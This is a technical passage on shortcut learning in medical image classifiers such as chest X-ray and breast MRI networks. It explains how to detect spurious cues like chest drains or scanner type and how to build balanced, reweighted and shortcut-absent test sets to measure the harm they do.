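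Each detector then had to pass two checks on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, where the positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and months. The researchers treated each detector's output as a prediction of COVID-19. On the original images, the AUROC should be near 0.5, and the DenseNet versions scored 0.48 for contrast and 0.56 for sharpness. After the researchers altered the contrast or sharpness of only the positive images, the matching detector scored 1.00.

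On COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection, the contrast detector separated positive from negative cases with an AUROC of 0.81, and the sharpness detector with 0.84. On three other collections, both detectors scored between 0.45 and 0.56. A classifier trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on held-out COVIDx images but only 0.57 to 0.61 on those three collections. One trained on the Henry Ford images scored 0.78 on Henry Ford images and 0.75 to 0.79 on other collections.

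The detectors find only the shortcuts they were trained to find, and COVIDx may well contain others that contributed to the collapse. A positive result also has no clear threshold. Zhang and colleagues count an AUROC that differs significantly from 0.5 as a sign of a shortcut, but one of the collections they cleared scored 0.45 for sharpness, with a confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.46. In a large collection, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the size of the difference is more useful than its significance.

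### Grouping the model's errors

Another approach starts with the trained classifier and looks for types of image on which it does unusually well or badly. Computer scientists call such a group a slice, which has nothing to do with the slices of an MRI scan. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, used the following procedure:

1. Take the classifier's internal representation of each image, just before its final output.
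2. Compress this to 128 numbers with an extra layer trained on the same diagnosis.
3. Cluster the diseased and healthy images separately, so that similar images fall together.
4. Rank the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label (0 or 1).
5. Look at images from the best and worst clusters and try to work out what distinguishes them.

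For pneumothorax, the comparison pointed to chest drains as the suspected shortcut. The classifiers gave images with drains a higher probability of pneumothorax in both datasets and both sexes, whether or not the patient had the condition.

For atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), the researchers noticed heart monitor wires in the images. They labelled 100 random images from each of four clusters, the best and worst for patients with atelectasis and the best and worst for patients without it. Among patients without atelectasis, wires appeared in 95% of the labelled images from the worst cluster and 10% of those from the best. Among patients with atelectasis, wires appeared in 50% from the worst cluster and 99% from the best. The researchers needed only 400 labels to find this pattern, which is what one would expect if the classifier treated wires as a sign of the disease.

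In the final step, a person has to recognise what the images have in common, and they might miss a faint noise pattern. The clusters may also differ in several ways at once. In the pneumothorax study, they differed in both drains and the patients' other diseases, and the clustering could not show which difference mattered.

### Comparing attribution maps

An attribution map is a heat map that estimates how much each part of an image contributed to a network's output. Testers often look through a few of these maps for suspicious bright spots. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces a statistical test, OSCAR, that compares maps from three networks: the classifier under examination, a reference trained on balanced data, and a network that predicts the suspected shortcut, such as the patient's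 sex.

The researchers divide every map into regions, rank the regions by importance, and take the median rank of each region across the test set. They then calculate the partial correlation between the examined classifier's ranking and the sex predictor's, which removes what the reference ranking explains. It is high if the classifier differs from the reference by relying on the same regions as the sex predictor.

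One experiment used a classifier for pleural effusion trained on 10,000 CheXpert X-rays, in which all but 50 cases followed the same association between sex and disease. The partial correlation was about 0.9 for one type of network and 0.8 for another. It fell towards zero as the share of conflicting cases rose to 40%, although sex remained almost as easy to read from the first network's internal features.

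OSCAR needs a label for the suspected shortcut, so it can only test shortcuts that someone already suspects. It also needs roughly aligned images and enough conflicting cases to train the reference. Even a high correlation shows only that two networks attend to the same places. They could be using different features there. For example, one could use the size of the optic disc and the other its internal structure.

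### Labelling by metadata, by hand and by a trained detector

Once researchers suspect a specific shortcut, they need to label every test image for it. The quickest source of labels is the metadata, which often includes the scanner, view, age and sex, but these entries need checking. Pedersen and colleagues found impossible or conflicting entries in two large public collections, including wrongly entered ages, patients recorded under both sexes, and an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung diseases.

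Chest drains usually need labelling by eye. *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023) presents NEATX, a set of such labels. Two of the researchers, neither with medical training, studied guidelines and then independently examined 3,709 pneumothorax-positive images from the NIH collection. They rated their certainty that a drain was present on a five-point scale from 0 to 1. The final labels cover the 3,543 images on which both were certain.

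They also labelled 1,011 PadChest images, and their drain labels agreed substantially with the collection's own (a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Spotting a tube seems easier than diagnosing a disease. For several diseases, the NIH labels, which software extracted from radiology reports, agreed poorly with the labels of experts who looked at the images.

Labellers have to decide what to do with doubtful cases. For *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), two students independently labelled CheXpert images for drains, reviewed their disagreements, and discarded any images they couldn't agree on. This makes the labels cleaner, but the discarded images are probably those with faint or partly hidden drains, and a classifier may behave differently on those than on obvious ones.

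Labelling tens of thousands of images by hand is rarely practical, so researchers train a detector on a hand-labelled subset and use it to label the rest. The NEATX team's best detector had AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.90 when tested against two sets of labels from a radiologist. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a detector that found every drain in a held-out part of NEATX, with an overall accuracy of 97.1%, though the paper warns that its labels may still contain errors.

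These figures do not measure how well a detector works on patients without a pneumothorax, because the NIH part of NEATX has none. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) needed drain labels for those patients in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, so they trained a detector on the NEATX positives and applied it to the pneumothorax-negative images. Pedersen and colleagues later used the same automatic labels. They inspected five images and found drains in three that the detector had labelled drain-free, all of them small and near an upper corner. This check is too small to give an error rate. Even if the five images had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%.

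Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, used a weaker drain detector more cautiously. It had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 CheXpert images, and they kept only images that scored below the 10th or above the 90th percentile of the validation scores. This probably removed most of the errors, but it also removed most of the images, and those with the most obvious drains were the most likely to stay.

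### How label errors shrink the measured effect

Suppose a balanced test set has the right diagnoses, but a share e of the cases in each of the four groups has the wrong drain label. Changing the drain label turns an aligned case into a conflicting one and vice versa, so each group contains a share e of cases that belong in the other. If the true accuracies are a and c, the tester measures (1 − e)a + ec for the aligned cases and (1 − e)c + ea for the conflicting ones. The difference is

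(1 − 2e)(a − c).

In the earlier example, the model was right on 98% of aligned cases and 60% of conflicting ones, a difference of 0.38. With e = 0.1, the tester would measure 94.2% and 63.8%, a difference of 0.304. At e = 0.5, the labels carry no information, so the measured difference is zero. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar identity to adjust fairness measures when labels such as race or sex are unreliable.

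The errors in this example cancel out in the balanced accuracy, which stays at 79%. They no longer cancel if the tester uses faulty labels to pick the balanced set from a strongly correlated collection. If the collection has 950 aligned and 50 conflicting images, and the detector mislabels 10% of each group, it labels 140 images as conflicting, of which 95 are really aligned. The factor becomes (1 − e₁ − e₂), where e₁ and e₂ are the shares of wrong labels among the images labelled aligned and conflicting, respectively. In this case it is about 0.32.

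The measured difference is now only 0.12. A test set with equal numbers of cases labelled aligned and conflicting would give an accuracy of about 92% instead of 79%, so the gap would appear to be 4 points rather than the true 17. A detector that is 90% accurate can therefore hide most of the harm, because mislabelled common cases outnumber the rare cases that matter most.

A tester can estimate the labelling errors by checking a random sample from each group by hand, and then divide the measured difference by the relevant factor. If 10 of 100 checked images are mislabelled, the true share is probably between 5% and 18%. The correction assumes that the model is as accurate on mislabelled images as on others of the same true type. This may be false, because a drain too faint for the detector to find may also be too faint for the model to use.

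### The four-cell table

The labels make it possible to count the test images with each combination of disease and shortcut. The table below gives Pedersen and colleagues' counts for the NIH test set.

| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| **Pneumothorax** | 1,692 (aligned) | 973 (conflicting) |
| **No pneumothorax** | 10,494 (conflicting) | 12,437 (aligned) |

The smallest cell limits the size of a balanced test set. With 973 images in each of the four cells, the set could have at most 3,892 images, and fewer if the tester allows only one image per patient.

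The table can also reveal suspicious labels. By these counts, 46% of images without a pneumothorax show a drain. In the hand-labelled CheXpert sample that Olesen and colleagues used, the figures were 23.0% for men and 14.7% for women. The hospitals may differ, but it seems likely that the automatic detector marked drains in many images that had none, as well as missing some real ones. If so, the modest difference in AUROC that Pedersen and colleagues found between images with and without drains is hard to interpret.

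The CheXpert figures also show that sampling by drain can change the mix of men and women. A test designer therefore needs to know the number of patients in each cell and their age, sex, scanner and view, as well as where the drain labels came from and their error rate in a hand-checked sample.

Finally, the table shows whether the ordinary test set could reveal a gap. Drains appear in 63% of the images with a pneumothorax and 46% of those without, and only 10% of the images show a pneumothorax. With these numbers, the earlier formula for accuracy gives a gap of 0.0165 × (D₁ + D₀). D₁ and D₀ are each at most 1, so removing the correlation could lower accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points, even for a model that only detected drains.

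## Choosing and building the correlation-free test set

A tester can use images with shortcut labels to build a balanced or a shortcut-absent test set. The same model can score very differently on the two. Reversed and external test sets are useful additions, although a reversed set contains a correlation and an external set may too. The table uses the chest drain as its example.

| Test set | Patients | What the score measures |
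|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Drains are equally common with and without a pneumothorax | Performance when drains are around but carry no information |
| Shortcut-absent | Nobody has a drain | Performance on patients whom nobody has treated yet |
| Reversed | Most pneumothorax patients have no drain, and most of the others do | Performance when the drain usually points to the wrong answer |
| External | Another hospital's patients, with whatever drains they have | Performance at that hospital, for all reasons combined |

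The choice depends on where the model will be used. In an emergency department, most patients checked for a collapsed lung do not have a drain, so a shortcut-absent test set resembles the patients there. In intensive care, many patients still have a drain after the lung has re-expanded. A model that raises an alarm for every drain would produce many false alarms there, and only a test set that includes such patients can reveal this problem.

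Some shortcuts can't be absent from a test set, because every X-ray comes from some scanner and every patient has an age. The tester could use images from a single scanner, but this would not show how the model ranks patients from different scanners against each other.

A shortcut-absent set has the same weakness when the shortcut is a drain. A balanced set can expose the model described earlier that adds the same amount to the score of every image with a drain, but a set with no drains can't.

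### When the original test set lacks the training correlation

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens tested the same networks on three versions of each test set. They created a strong correlation in the training data. They selected chest X-rays from CheXpert so that patient sex and pleural effusion were paired one way in 95% of the images and the opposite way in 5%. About half the images showed an effusion, and about half came from each sex.

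They did the same with retinal scans from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to image the layers of the retina in cross-section. The task was to detect drusen, deposits under the retina. The shortcut was a digital filter that weakened a narrow band of fine detail to imitate noise from image acquisition. A simpler experiment used handwritten digits, with stroke thickness as the shortcut.

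The "original" test set was the standard test set supplied with each collection. The balanced set was a subsample without the correlation, and 95% of the cases in the reversed set conflicted with the correlation. The AUROCs are for the standard networks, which had no protection against shortcuts.

| Task | Shortcut | Original | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 or 5–9 | Stroke thickness | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
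| Pleural effusion | Patient sex | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Drusen | Filter | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

The effusion network scored the same on the original and balanced sets but ranked patients slightly worse than chance on the reversed set, so it clearly relied on sex. Comparing the first two sets did not reveal this because the original test images had only the collection's own association between sex and effusion, which was probably weak, given the equal scores. Nobody had selected those images to match the training data. A weak association puts p close to ½ in the earlier accuracy formula, (p − ½)(a − c), so the difference would have been close to zero however much the network relied on sex.

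The difference between 0.79 and 0.79 is therefore not a generalisation gap, which requires a held-out set with the training correlation. Müller and Berens don't report a score on such a set, but the pair weights used earlier for AUROC allow a rough estimate. Let A be the AUROC for pairs in which both cases are aligned, C for pairs in which both are conflicting, and B the average for pairs of the same sex. If the sets differ only in the correlation and have equal numbers of each label and each sex,

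0.25A + 0.5B + 0.25C = 0.79 (balanced)

0.0025A + 0.095B + 0.9025C = 0.46 (reversed).

Two equations cannot determine three unknowns, but A is at most 1, and aligned pairs should be at least as easy for this network as same-sex pairs. Within those limits, the AUROC on a test set with 95% aligned cases would be between about 0.92 and 0.99, and the true gap would be between 0.13 and 0.20.

The researchers also found direct evidence of harm by training a network on the same images but repeating the rare combinations until sex and effusion were no longer correlated. This network scored 0.88 on both the original and balanced sets. Compared with it, the standard network fell short by 0.09. The rebalanced network is only an approximate reference, however. Its score still dropped to 0.84 on the reversed set, so it may have still relied partly on sex, and a network trained on plenty of uncorrelated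 data might have done better.

In the drusen experiment, none of the original OCT images had the filter, so the "original" test set was really a shortcut-absent one. The network's score of 0.99 on this set shows that it could recognise drusen almost perfectly in unfiltered scans, despite its training. It made more mistakes when half the test images had the filter. The filter did not hide the drusen, since the best of the modified training methods still scored 0.99 on the balanced set. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the standard deviation across five training runs was 0.05 on the balanced set and 0.15 on the reversed one.

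### What the network learned besides the shortcut

Scores on a balanced test set and a shortcut-absent one can together show whether a model learned anything about the disease. The experiment by Boland and colleagues is a good example because the shortcut was a perfect predictor in training, so the networks could predict the training labels without learning anything else. They trained on 2,914 chest X-rays, half with a pneumothorax, and the test set had 600 with a pneumothorax and 300 without.

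An earlier table compared these networks with the reference model on the balanced and shortcut-absent sets. The researchers also tested them on 1,000 X-rays from MIMIC, a collection from a different hospital, without adding any shortcut.

| Shortcut | Network | Balanced | Shortcut-absent | External |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving square | Reference | 0.752 | 0.754 | 0.737 |
| Moving square | Examined | 0.554 | 0.704 | 0.688 |
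| Noise | Reference | 0.709 | 0.754 | 0.737 |
| Noise | Examined | 0.489 | 0.491 | 0.461 |

The moving-square network scored 0.704 on images without squares, so it had learned something about pneumothorax. Its balanced score of 0.554 can be used to estimate how well it detected pneumothorax when a square was present. Suppose that half the images in each class had a square, and that the network always ranked an image with a square above one without. Among pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, it would then rank a quarter correctly and another quarter incorrectly because of the square alone. Pairs without squares have an AUROC of about 0.704, so pairs in which both images have a square must have an AUROC of about 0.51 to bring the overall figure to 0.554. That is close to chance, which means the network could no longer distinguish sick patients from healthy ones once a square was present.

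Boland and colleagues similarly suggest, based on the scores, that a biased training set does not necessarily stop a network from learning the disease, but can make it rely on a shortcut instead when one is available.

Despite its AUROC of 0.704, the network detected less than 1% of the pneumothoraces without a square in the balanced set when the decision threshold was 0.5. Its sensitivity was 0.991 higher for pneumothorax images with a square than for those without, and sensitivity can't exceed 1. The network often ranked patients without a square above healthy ones, but it gave nearly all of them a probability below 0.5, so a hospital that used this threshold would miss almost every case. A shortcut-absent test should therefore report sensitivity at the intended threshold as well as AUROC. Choosing a new threshold on images without squares could recover some of the missed cases.

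The noise network did no better than chance on the external set either, so its outputs contained no usable information about pneumothorax, though its internal layers could still have held some trace of the disease. The researchers attached small classifiers to the networks' internal layers to find where the shortcuts took effect. Noise made the network overconfident from the earliest layers, whereas the squares did so mainly in later ones. Perhaps the noise was so easy to detect that the network fitted the training labels before it could learn anything harder.

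### What an external test adds

At the other hospital, AUROC fell by 0.017 for the reference model and by 0.016 for the moving-square network. The network's shortfall relative to the reference model was therefore 0.05 at both hospitals. In this case, the external set worked like a shortcut-absent set with different patients, and the reference model made it possible to separate the effect of the new hospital from the effect of the shortcut.

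However, the external test missed the network's worst failure. MIMIC has no added squares, so the score of 0.688 doesn't reveal that the network's score falls to 0.554 when squares are common in both classes. If the shortcut also accompanies the disease at another hospital, as drains usually accompany pneumothorax, the external score may be just as inflated as the original.

An external score can make a useless model look acceptable. Boland and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs of skin lesions. A network trained with noise as the shortcut scored 0.498 on shortcut-absent images from the original collection, against 0.811 for the reference. On a second, external collection, it scored 0.645, against 0.677 for the reference. A tester with only the external results would conclude that the noise had done little harm. The researchers do not explain the difference. The second collection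 had only 138 images, which leaves a margin of about 0.09 around each score. Its images may also differ in texture in a way that happened to suit this network.

External images therefore need shortcut labels too, so that the tester can make a four-cell table for the new hospital, calculate a balanced score from it, and compare that score with the original hospital's.

### Splitting by patient and subsampling

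The first step in building any of these sets is to split the data by patient, as usual. This is especially important with treatment devices, because the same patient often has one X-ray before the drain goes in and several afterwards. If the later images are in the training set, the network may correctly label the untreated pneumothorax in the earlier one by recognising the patient's ribs or spine instead of the pneumothorax itself.

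Suppose a hospital has 1,000 held-out cases, one image per patient, of which half show a pneumothorax and 95% are aligned.

| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| **Pneumothorax** | 475 | 25 |
| **No pneumothorax** | 25 | 475 |

The simplest way to balance the set is to keep all 50 conflicting cases and draw 25 at random from each large cell. This gives 100 cases and discards 900. Each draw would give a slightly different score, so the tester should repeat the draw many times and average the scores.

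The four cells don't have to be equal, because balance only requires drains to be equally common in both classes. This can save a lot of data. In the NIH test set described earlier, four equal cells would allow only 3,892 images. But drains appear in 46% of the images without a pneumothorax, and the tester could match that figure by keeping all 973 pneumothorax images without a drain and 821 of the 1,692 with one. All 22,931 images without a pneumothorax can stay. The balanced set then has 24,725 images, although the estimate for untreated pneumothorax still depends on the same 973. (The drain labels in that collection are unreliable, so a real test would need better ones.)

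For a shortcut-absent set, the tester keeps only the right-hand column of the table, which has 25 pneumothorax cases and 475 others. Missed drains are a serious problem in this set. A detector that misses 5% of drains would add about 24 treated pneumothorax patients to the 25 untreated ones, and the model's success on the treated patients would be counted as success on untreated disease. Someone could check all 49 pneumothorax images by eye in about an hour.

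A reversed set with 95% conflicting cases could contain only about 53 of these 1,000 patients. It would also add little information. It uses the same patients as the balanced set in different proportions, so the tester can calculate its score from the balanced set's results with the earlier formulas. The reversed score is still worth reporting because it makes reliance on the shortcut easy to see, as it did for pleural effusion and sex.

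If the model has not been trained yet, the conflicting cases are needed for both training and testing. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* describes confound-isolating cross-validation, which uses subsampling to create a test set where the label and the confound are independent, and trains on the remaining patients. When conflicting cases are rare, this leaves few of them for training. If the tester takes 20 cases from each cell in the example, the remaining 920 patients include only 10 conflicting ones. The share of aligned cases in the training data rises from 95% to 98.9%, so the network will probably rely on drains more than one trained on the full collection would. The gap would then overstate the problem in the model that the hospital plans to use.

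### Matching the remaining differences

Patients with and without drains can still differ in other ways after the test set is balanced for drains. Doctors often leave a small pneumothorax to heal by itself, so untreated cases may be harder to see. Patients with drains are also more likely to have a bedside X-ray. These differences might make a model do worse on untreated patients even if it ignored drains.

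Matching reduces such differences. For each untreated pneumothorax, the tester looks for a treated one from the same scanner, in the same view, in a patient of the same sex and similar age. The tester matches healthy patients with and without drains in the same way. If a radiologist has measured the size of each pneumothorax, the tester can match on that too.

Each additional variable makes matches harder to find, and dropping unmatched patients is a serious loss when there are only 25 untreated cases. The matched set may also no longer resemble the hospital's patients. If only large untreated pneumothoraces have a treated counterpart, for instance, the result is weak evidence about the small ones that the model is most likely to miss. Matching also can't correct for variables that nobody recorded. A sensible compromise is to match on the one or two variables that differ most between the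 cells and publish the remaining differences in a table.

### Reweighting

Instead of discarding aligned cases, the tester can keep every image and give the rare combinations more weight. Makar and colleagues use the weight

u(y, v) = P(y)P(v) / P(y, v),

where y is the disease label and v the shortcut label. The numerator is how common the combination would be if the two were independent, and the denominator is how common it actually is. In the 1,000-case example, an aligned case has a weight of 0.25/0.475, or about 0.53, and a conflicting case has a weight of 0.25/0.025, or 10. Each conflicting case therefore counts 19 times as much as an aligned one.

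To see why this works, let r(y, v) be the model's average loss on one combination. Its average loss on the source data is the sum of P(y, v)r(y, v) over the four combinations. Multiplying each term by u(y, v) cancels P(y, v) and leaves

Σ P(y)P(v) r(y, v),

which is the average loss on the unconfounded distribution P°. The same calculation works for accuracy. For AUROC, the tester weights each pair by the product of the weights of its two cases.

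The derivation assumes that r(y, v) is the same in both distributions. If the untreated patients in the sample are unusual, weighting them by 10 magnifies the effect of their differences. The derivation also requires overlap, because reweighting cannot estimate r(y, v) for a combination of y and v that has no patients in the sample.

Weighting leaves the prevalence of the disease unchanged, while careless subsampling may change it. In the CheXpert experiment by Makar and colleagues, 30% of the training images showed pneumonia, but half of the images in the uncorrelated test set did. They compared AUROC, which doesn't depend on prevalence, so their comparison is still valid. If they had compared accuracy or precision, the change in prevalence could have altered the result by itself.

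The price of weighting is a less precise estimate. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision:

(Σu)² / Σu².

In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 5,263, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/5,263, or about 190. When half the cases are diseased and half have the shortcut, the formula simplifies to 4np(1 − p), where n is the number of cases and p is the share that are aligned. For 1,000 cases, the effective sample size is 640 when 80% are aligned and about 40 when 99% are.

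In practice, the advantage of weighting over subsampling can be smaller than their effective sizes of 190 and 100 suggest. For the earlier model, with accuracies of 98% on aligned cases and 60% on conflicting ones, the margin of error for the balanced accuracy is about 7.1 percentage points with subsampling and 6.8 with weighting. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 50 conflicting cases, which both methods use. The extra 900 aligned cases only refine the estimate of accuracy on aligned cases, which was already precise.

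### How many conflicting cases are enough

If a model is right on about 70% of the cases in a cell, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/n), where n is the number of cases. With 25 cases, the margin is 18 percentage points either way, so a true accuracy anywhere from about 52% to 88% is plausible. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases, so a margin of 9 points requires about 100 cases, and a margin of 5 points requires about 320.

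The uncertainty is larger for a difference between two small cells. If each has 25 cases and the model is right on about 70% of them, the margin of error for the difference is 25 percentage points. The test could then easily miss a large effect of the shortcut, so finding no significant difference would be very weak evidence that the effect is small.

When only 5% of pneumothorax patients have no drain, a random sample would need about 6,400 pneumothorax patients to include 320 without one. Searching for the rare cases usually takes less work, for example by looking for radiology reports that mention a pneumothorax but no drain and then checking the images. The tester has to test every model under comparison on cases found by the same search, and remember that these cases don't reflect how common each combination of pneumothorax and drain is.

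Several images of the same patient contain less information than the same number of images of different patients. The CheXpert test set that Müller and Berens used had 2,183 images from 827 patients, so treating the images as independent would make the margin of error too small. One solution is to calculate the margin by bootstrapping patients, which means drawing patients at random with replacement, keeping all of each patient's images, and repeating the analysis many times.

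Published error bars may leave out how much a score would vary with different test patients. Boland and colleagues trained five versions of each network and tested them all on the same images, so their standard deviations measure only the variation from training. For the AUROC of 0.704, they reported a standard deviation of 0.015, but a standard approximation gives a 95% margin of about 0.03 from the limited number of test images alone.

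A shortfall is usually more precise than either of the scores it is calculated from, as long as both models are tested on the same images. An image that is hard for one model is often hard for the other, so subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the random variation. Each bootstrap repetition should therefore draw one sample of patients and recalculate both scores from it.

### Estimating external performance without external data

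A hospital may have no conflicting cases, or may not know which shortcut to look for. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for this situation that needs neither shortcut labels nor outside data.

One method is to destroy the visible signs of disease and measure how well a network can still predict the label. The pixels of every image are randomly rearranged, with a new arrangement each time the image comes up in training. This removes all anatomy, including any tumours, and leaves only the image's histogram, which is the number of pixels at each brightness. A network trained and tested on shuffled images should have an AUROC of 0.5 if the histogram is unrelated to the label. A higher score suggests that scanners or settings differ between sick and healthy patients.

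The researchers then subtract this excess from the ordinary score:

estimated external AUROC = ordinary AUROC − shuffled AUROC + 0.5.

The formula was tested on data from 207,487 patients, including chest X-rays, CT scans, electrocardiograms (ECGs), lung sounds and hospital discharge notes. For each type of data, a model was trained on one collection, and the formula's estimate of its score on another collection was compared with the real score. The table shows some of the results.

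| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary | Shuffled | Estimate | Actual external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC X-rays | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MIMIC X-rays | NIH | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| CheXpert X-rays | MIMIC | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Public COVID-19 X-rays | Toronto hospitals | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans for lung disease | CT scans from radiotherapy planning | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
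| ECGs | ECGs from another hospital | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

On average, the ordinary score was 0.20 too high and the estimate was 0.04 too low. Errors in opposite directions cancel in these averages, but the estimate was also more accurate by absolute error, which averaged about 0.05 over the 11 comparisons, compared with about 0.17 for the ordinary score.

The estimate was closer than the ordinary score to the model's score at the new hospital in eight of the 11 comparisons. In the other three, all of chest X-ray models whose scores fell by 0.05 or less, the formula subtracted too much. It is therefore better at predicting large drops than small ones.

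The method also showed that pooling data from different hospitals does not eliminate shortcut learning. A network trained on MIMIC and NIH X-rays together had an ordinary AUROC of 0.85 and a shuffled AUROC of 0.68, higher than for MIMIC alone. Its AUROC on CheXpert was 0.69. Ong Ly and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to identify the source of each image and then used the shortcuts that worked for that source.

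The formula depends on the assumption that anything a network can learn from a shuffled image will fail elsewhere. The researchers checked this by testing the shuffled-image networks on shuffled images from the other collection. The average AUROC was 0.52, so most of the histogram information did not transfer. The ECG model was an exception at 0.60, and it had by far the worst estimate. One of its two diagnoses was an enlarged heart muscle, which tends to raise the voltages in an ECG. Shuffling preserves those voltages, so the method probably counted a real sign of disease as a shortcut.

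The estimate can also be too high. A shortcut that depends on shape or position, such as a marker that appears on the left in one class and on the right in the other, may leave the histogram almost unchanged, so the shuffled network would miss it. The method might also miss a thin chest drain because it covers so few pixels. The researchers warn that their estimate is not a lower limit on external performance, and they suggest other ways of hiding the disease, such as masking the lungs, when shuffling is unsuitable.

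The subtraction also assumes that the ordinary network relies on the histogram as much as the shuffled one does. A network may rely little on brightness when the disease is easy to detect. Ong Ly and colleagues give the example of metal hip implants on a CT scan, which are so obvious that a model would hardly need a shortcut. The shuffled network can use only the histogram, so its score measures how much predictive information the histogram contains, which may be more than the ordinary network uses. A developer could also make a model look unbiased by training the shuffled network badly.

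## Training on a deliberately introduced correlation

When a hospital's data already contains a spurious correlation, the cases that break the correlation are scarce and often differ from the rest in other ways. Experimenters can avoid this problem by creating the correlation themselves. They train one network on data in which some feature always, or nearly always, accompanies the label, and a reference network on data without that correlation. They then test both on the same held-out patients, without the correlation, and measure how much worse the first network performs. Because both networks are tested on the same patients, an unusually difficult test set can't explain the difference.

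The experiment measures susceptibility, meaning how readily a type of network learns a shortcut when the training data reward it.

### Five features in breast MRI

Won and colleagues built SpurBreast from a Duke University collection of breast MRI scans, each with about 250 slices. The network had to tell slices with a tumour from slices without one. All of the roughly 900 patients had invasive breast cancer, so the tumour-free slices came from other parts of their scans. The researchers discarded the slices between the tumour and tumour-free regions, where the label would be doubtful.

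They first chose 150 patients at random as the test set, which has 6,788 images. They then examined more than 100 recorded features of the patients, scanners and scans. Many were unusable because entries were missing or too few patients had the feature, and the paper reports results for five. To test a feature, they arranged the training and validation sets so that it matched the label perfectly, as in the earlier field-strength example. For ethnicity, the tumour images came from Caucasian patients and the tumour-free ones from Asian patients. They also trained three baseline networks on randomly chosen patients.

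The table gives the accuracies of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network.

| Feature tied to the label | Training patients | Training images | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (small baseline) | 150 | 6,490 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| None (medium baseline) | 400 | 19,252 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| None (large baseline) | 600 | 29,196 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Magnetic field strength | 400 | 9,562 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
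| Vertical alignment | 500 | 24,138 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Ethnicity | 200 | 4,974 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Menopause status | 400 | 10,488 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Surgery type | 400 | 7,860 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Field strength is 1.5 or 3 tesla, depending on the scanner. It affects noise and resolution across the whole image, although Won and colleagues could not tell the two kinds of image apart by eye. Vertical alignment records whether the researchers had flipped the image upside down. The network classified all 1.5-tesla images as tumours and all 3-tesla images as tumour-free. In the alignment experiment, it likewise classified images by whether they were flipped. The researchers repeated both experiments ten times with different random patients. Each time, validation accuracy reached about 100% within a few passes through the training data, while test accuracy stayed near 50%.

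Ethnicity and menopause status had a milder effect, with validation accuracy about 10 points above the baselines and test accuracy 5 or 6 points below the smaller baselines. Surgery type raised validation accuracy little if at all. It describes the operation planned for the patient, so it could show in the scan only indirectly, for instance through tumour size.

The accuracy of the other network, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, also fell sharply from validation to the test set for field strength (0.99 to 0.55) and alignment (1.00 to 0.52). But it hardly learned the menopause shortcut. Its validation accuracy was 0.71, compared with 0.85 for ResNet-50, and its test accuracy of 0.69 was nearly the same as ResNet-50's. Susceptibility to a shortcut therefore depends on the network and how it was trained, as well as on the feature.

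The difference between validation and test accuracy is a poor measure of the harm here. For the field-strength network the difference is 47 points, but the network could not have reached its validation score of 0.99 from the tumours alone. The baselines also scored 2 to 6 points higher on the test patients than on the validation patients, which suggests that the test patients happened to be easier. The field-strength network scored 25 points lower than the small and medium baselines on the same test images.

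### Whether the arrangement explains the drop

The training sets differ in size as well as in correlation. The field-strength network had as many patients as the medium baseline but half as many images, apparently because each patient supplied only tumour slices or only tumour-free slices. The smaller number of images can't explain its failure, since the small baseline had even fewer and scored 0.77. But the ethnicity network trained on fewer images than any baseline, which might account for some of its 5-point shortfall.

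Chance might also account for some of it. The margin of error for an accuracy of 0.77 would be 1 percentage point if every slice were independent, and 7 points if all the slices from one patient counted as a single case. The actual margin is somewhere between the two. Won and colleagues repeated only the experiments on field strength and alignment.

Taking only one kind of slice from each patient also lets the network memorise patients instead of learning about tumours. In the ethnicity data, recognising a patient's anatomy is enough to label every training image correctly, whereas in the baseline data it doesn't help because the same patient appears with both labels. A useful control would be a network trained on patients split at random, with half supplying only tumour slices and the other half only tumour-free ones. If the ethnicity network performed worse than this control, the further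 drop would be due to the difference between the groups. That difference might not be ethnicity itself, because the groups could also differ in age or breast density.

The comparison also assumes that the features are independent of the label in the test set. Randomly sampling patients doesn't guarantee this, but it should be roughly true here for features of the patient or scanner, because each test patient can supply slices both with and without tumour. These features could still correlate with the label if, for example, patients scanned at 1.5 tesla had larger tumours and therefore more tumour slices.

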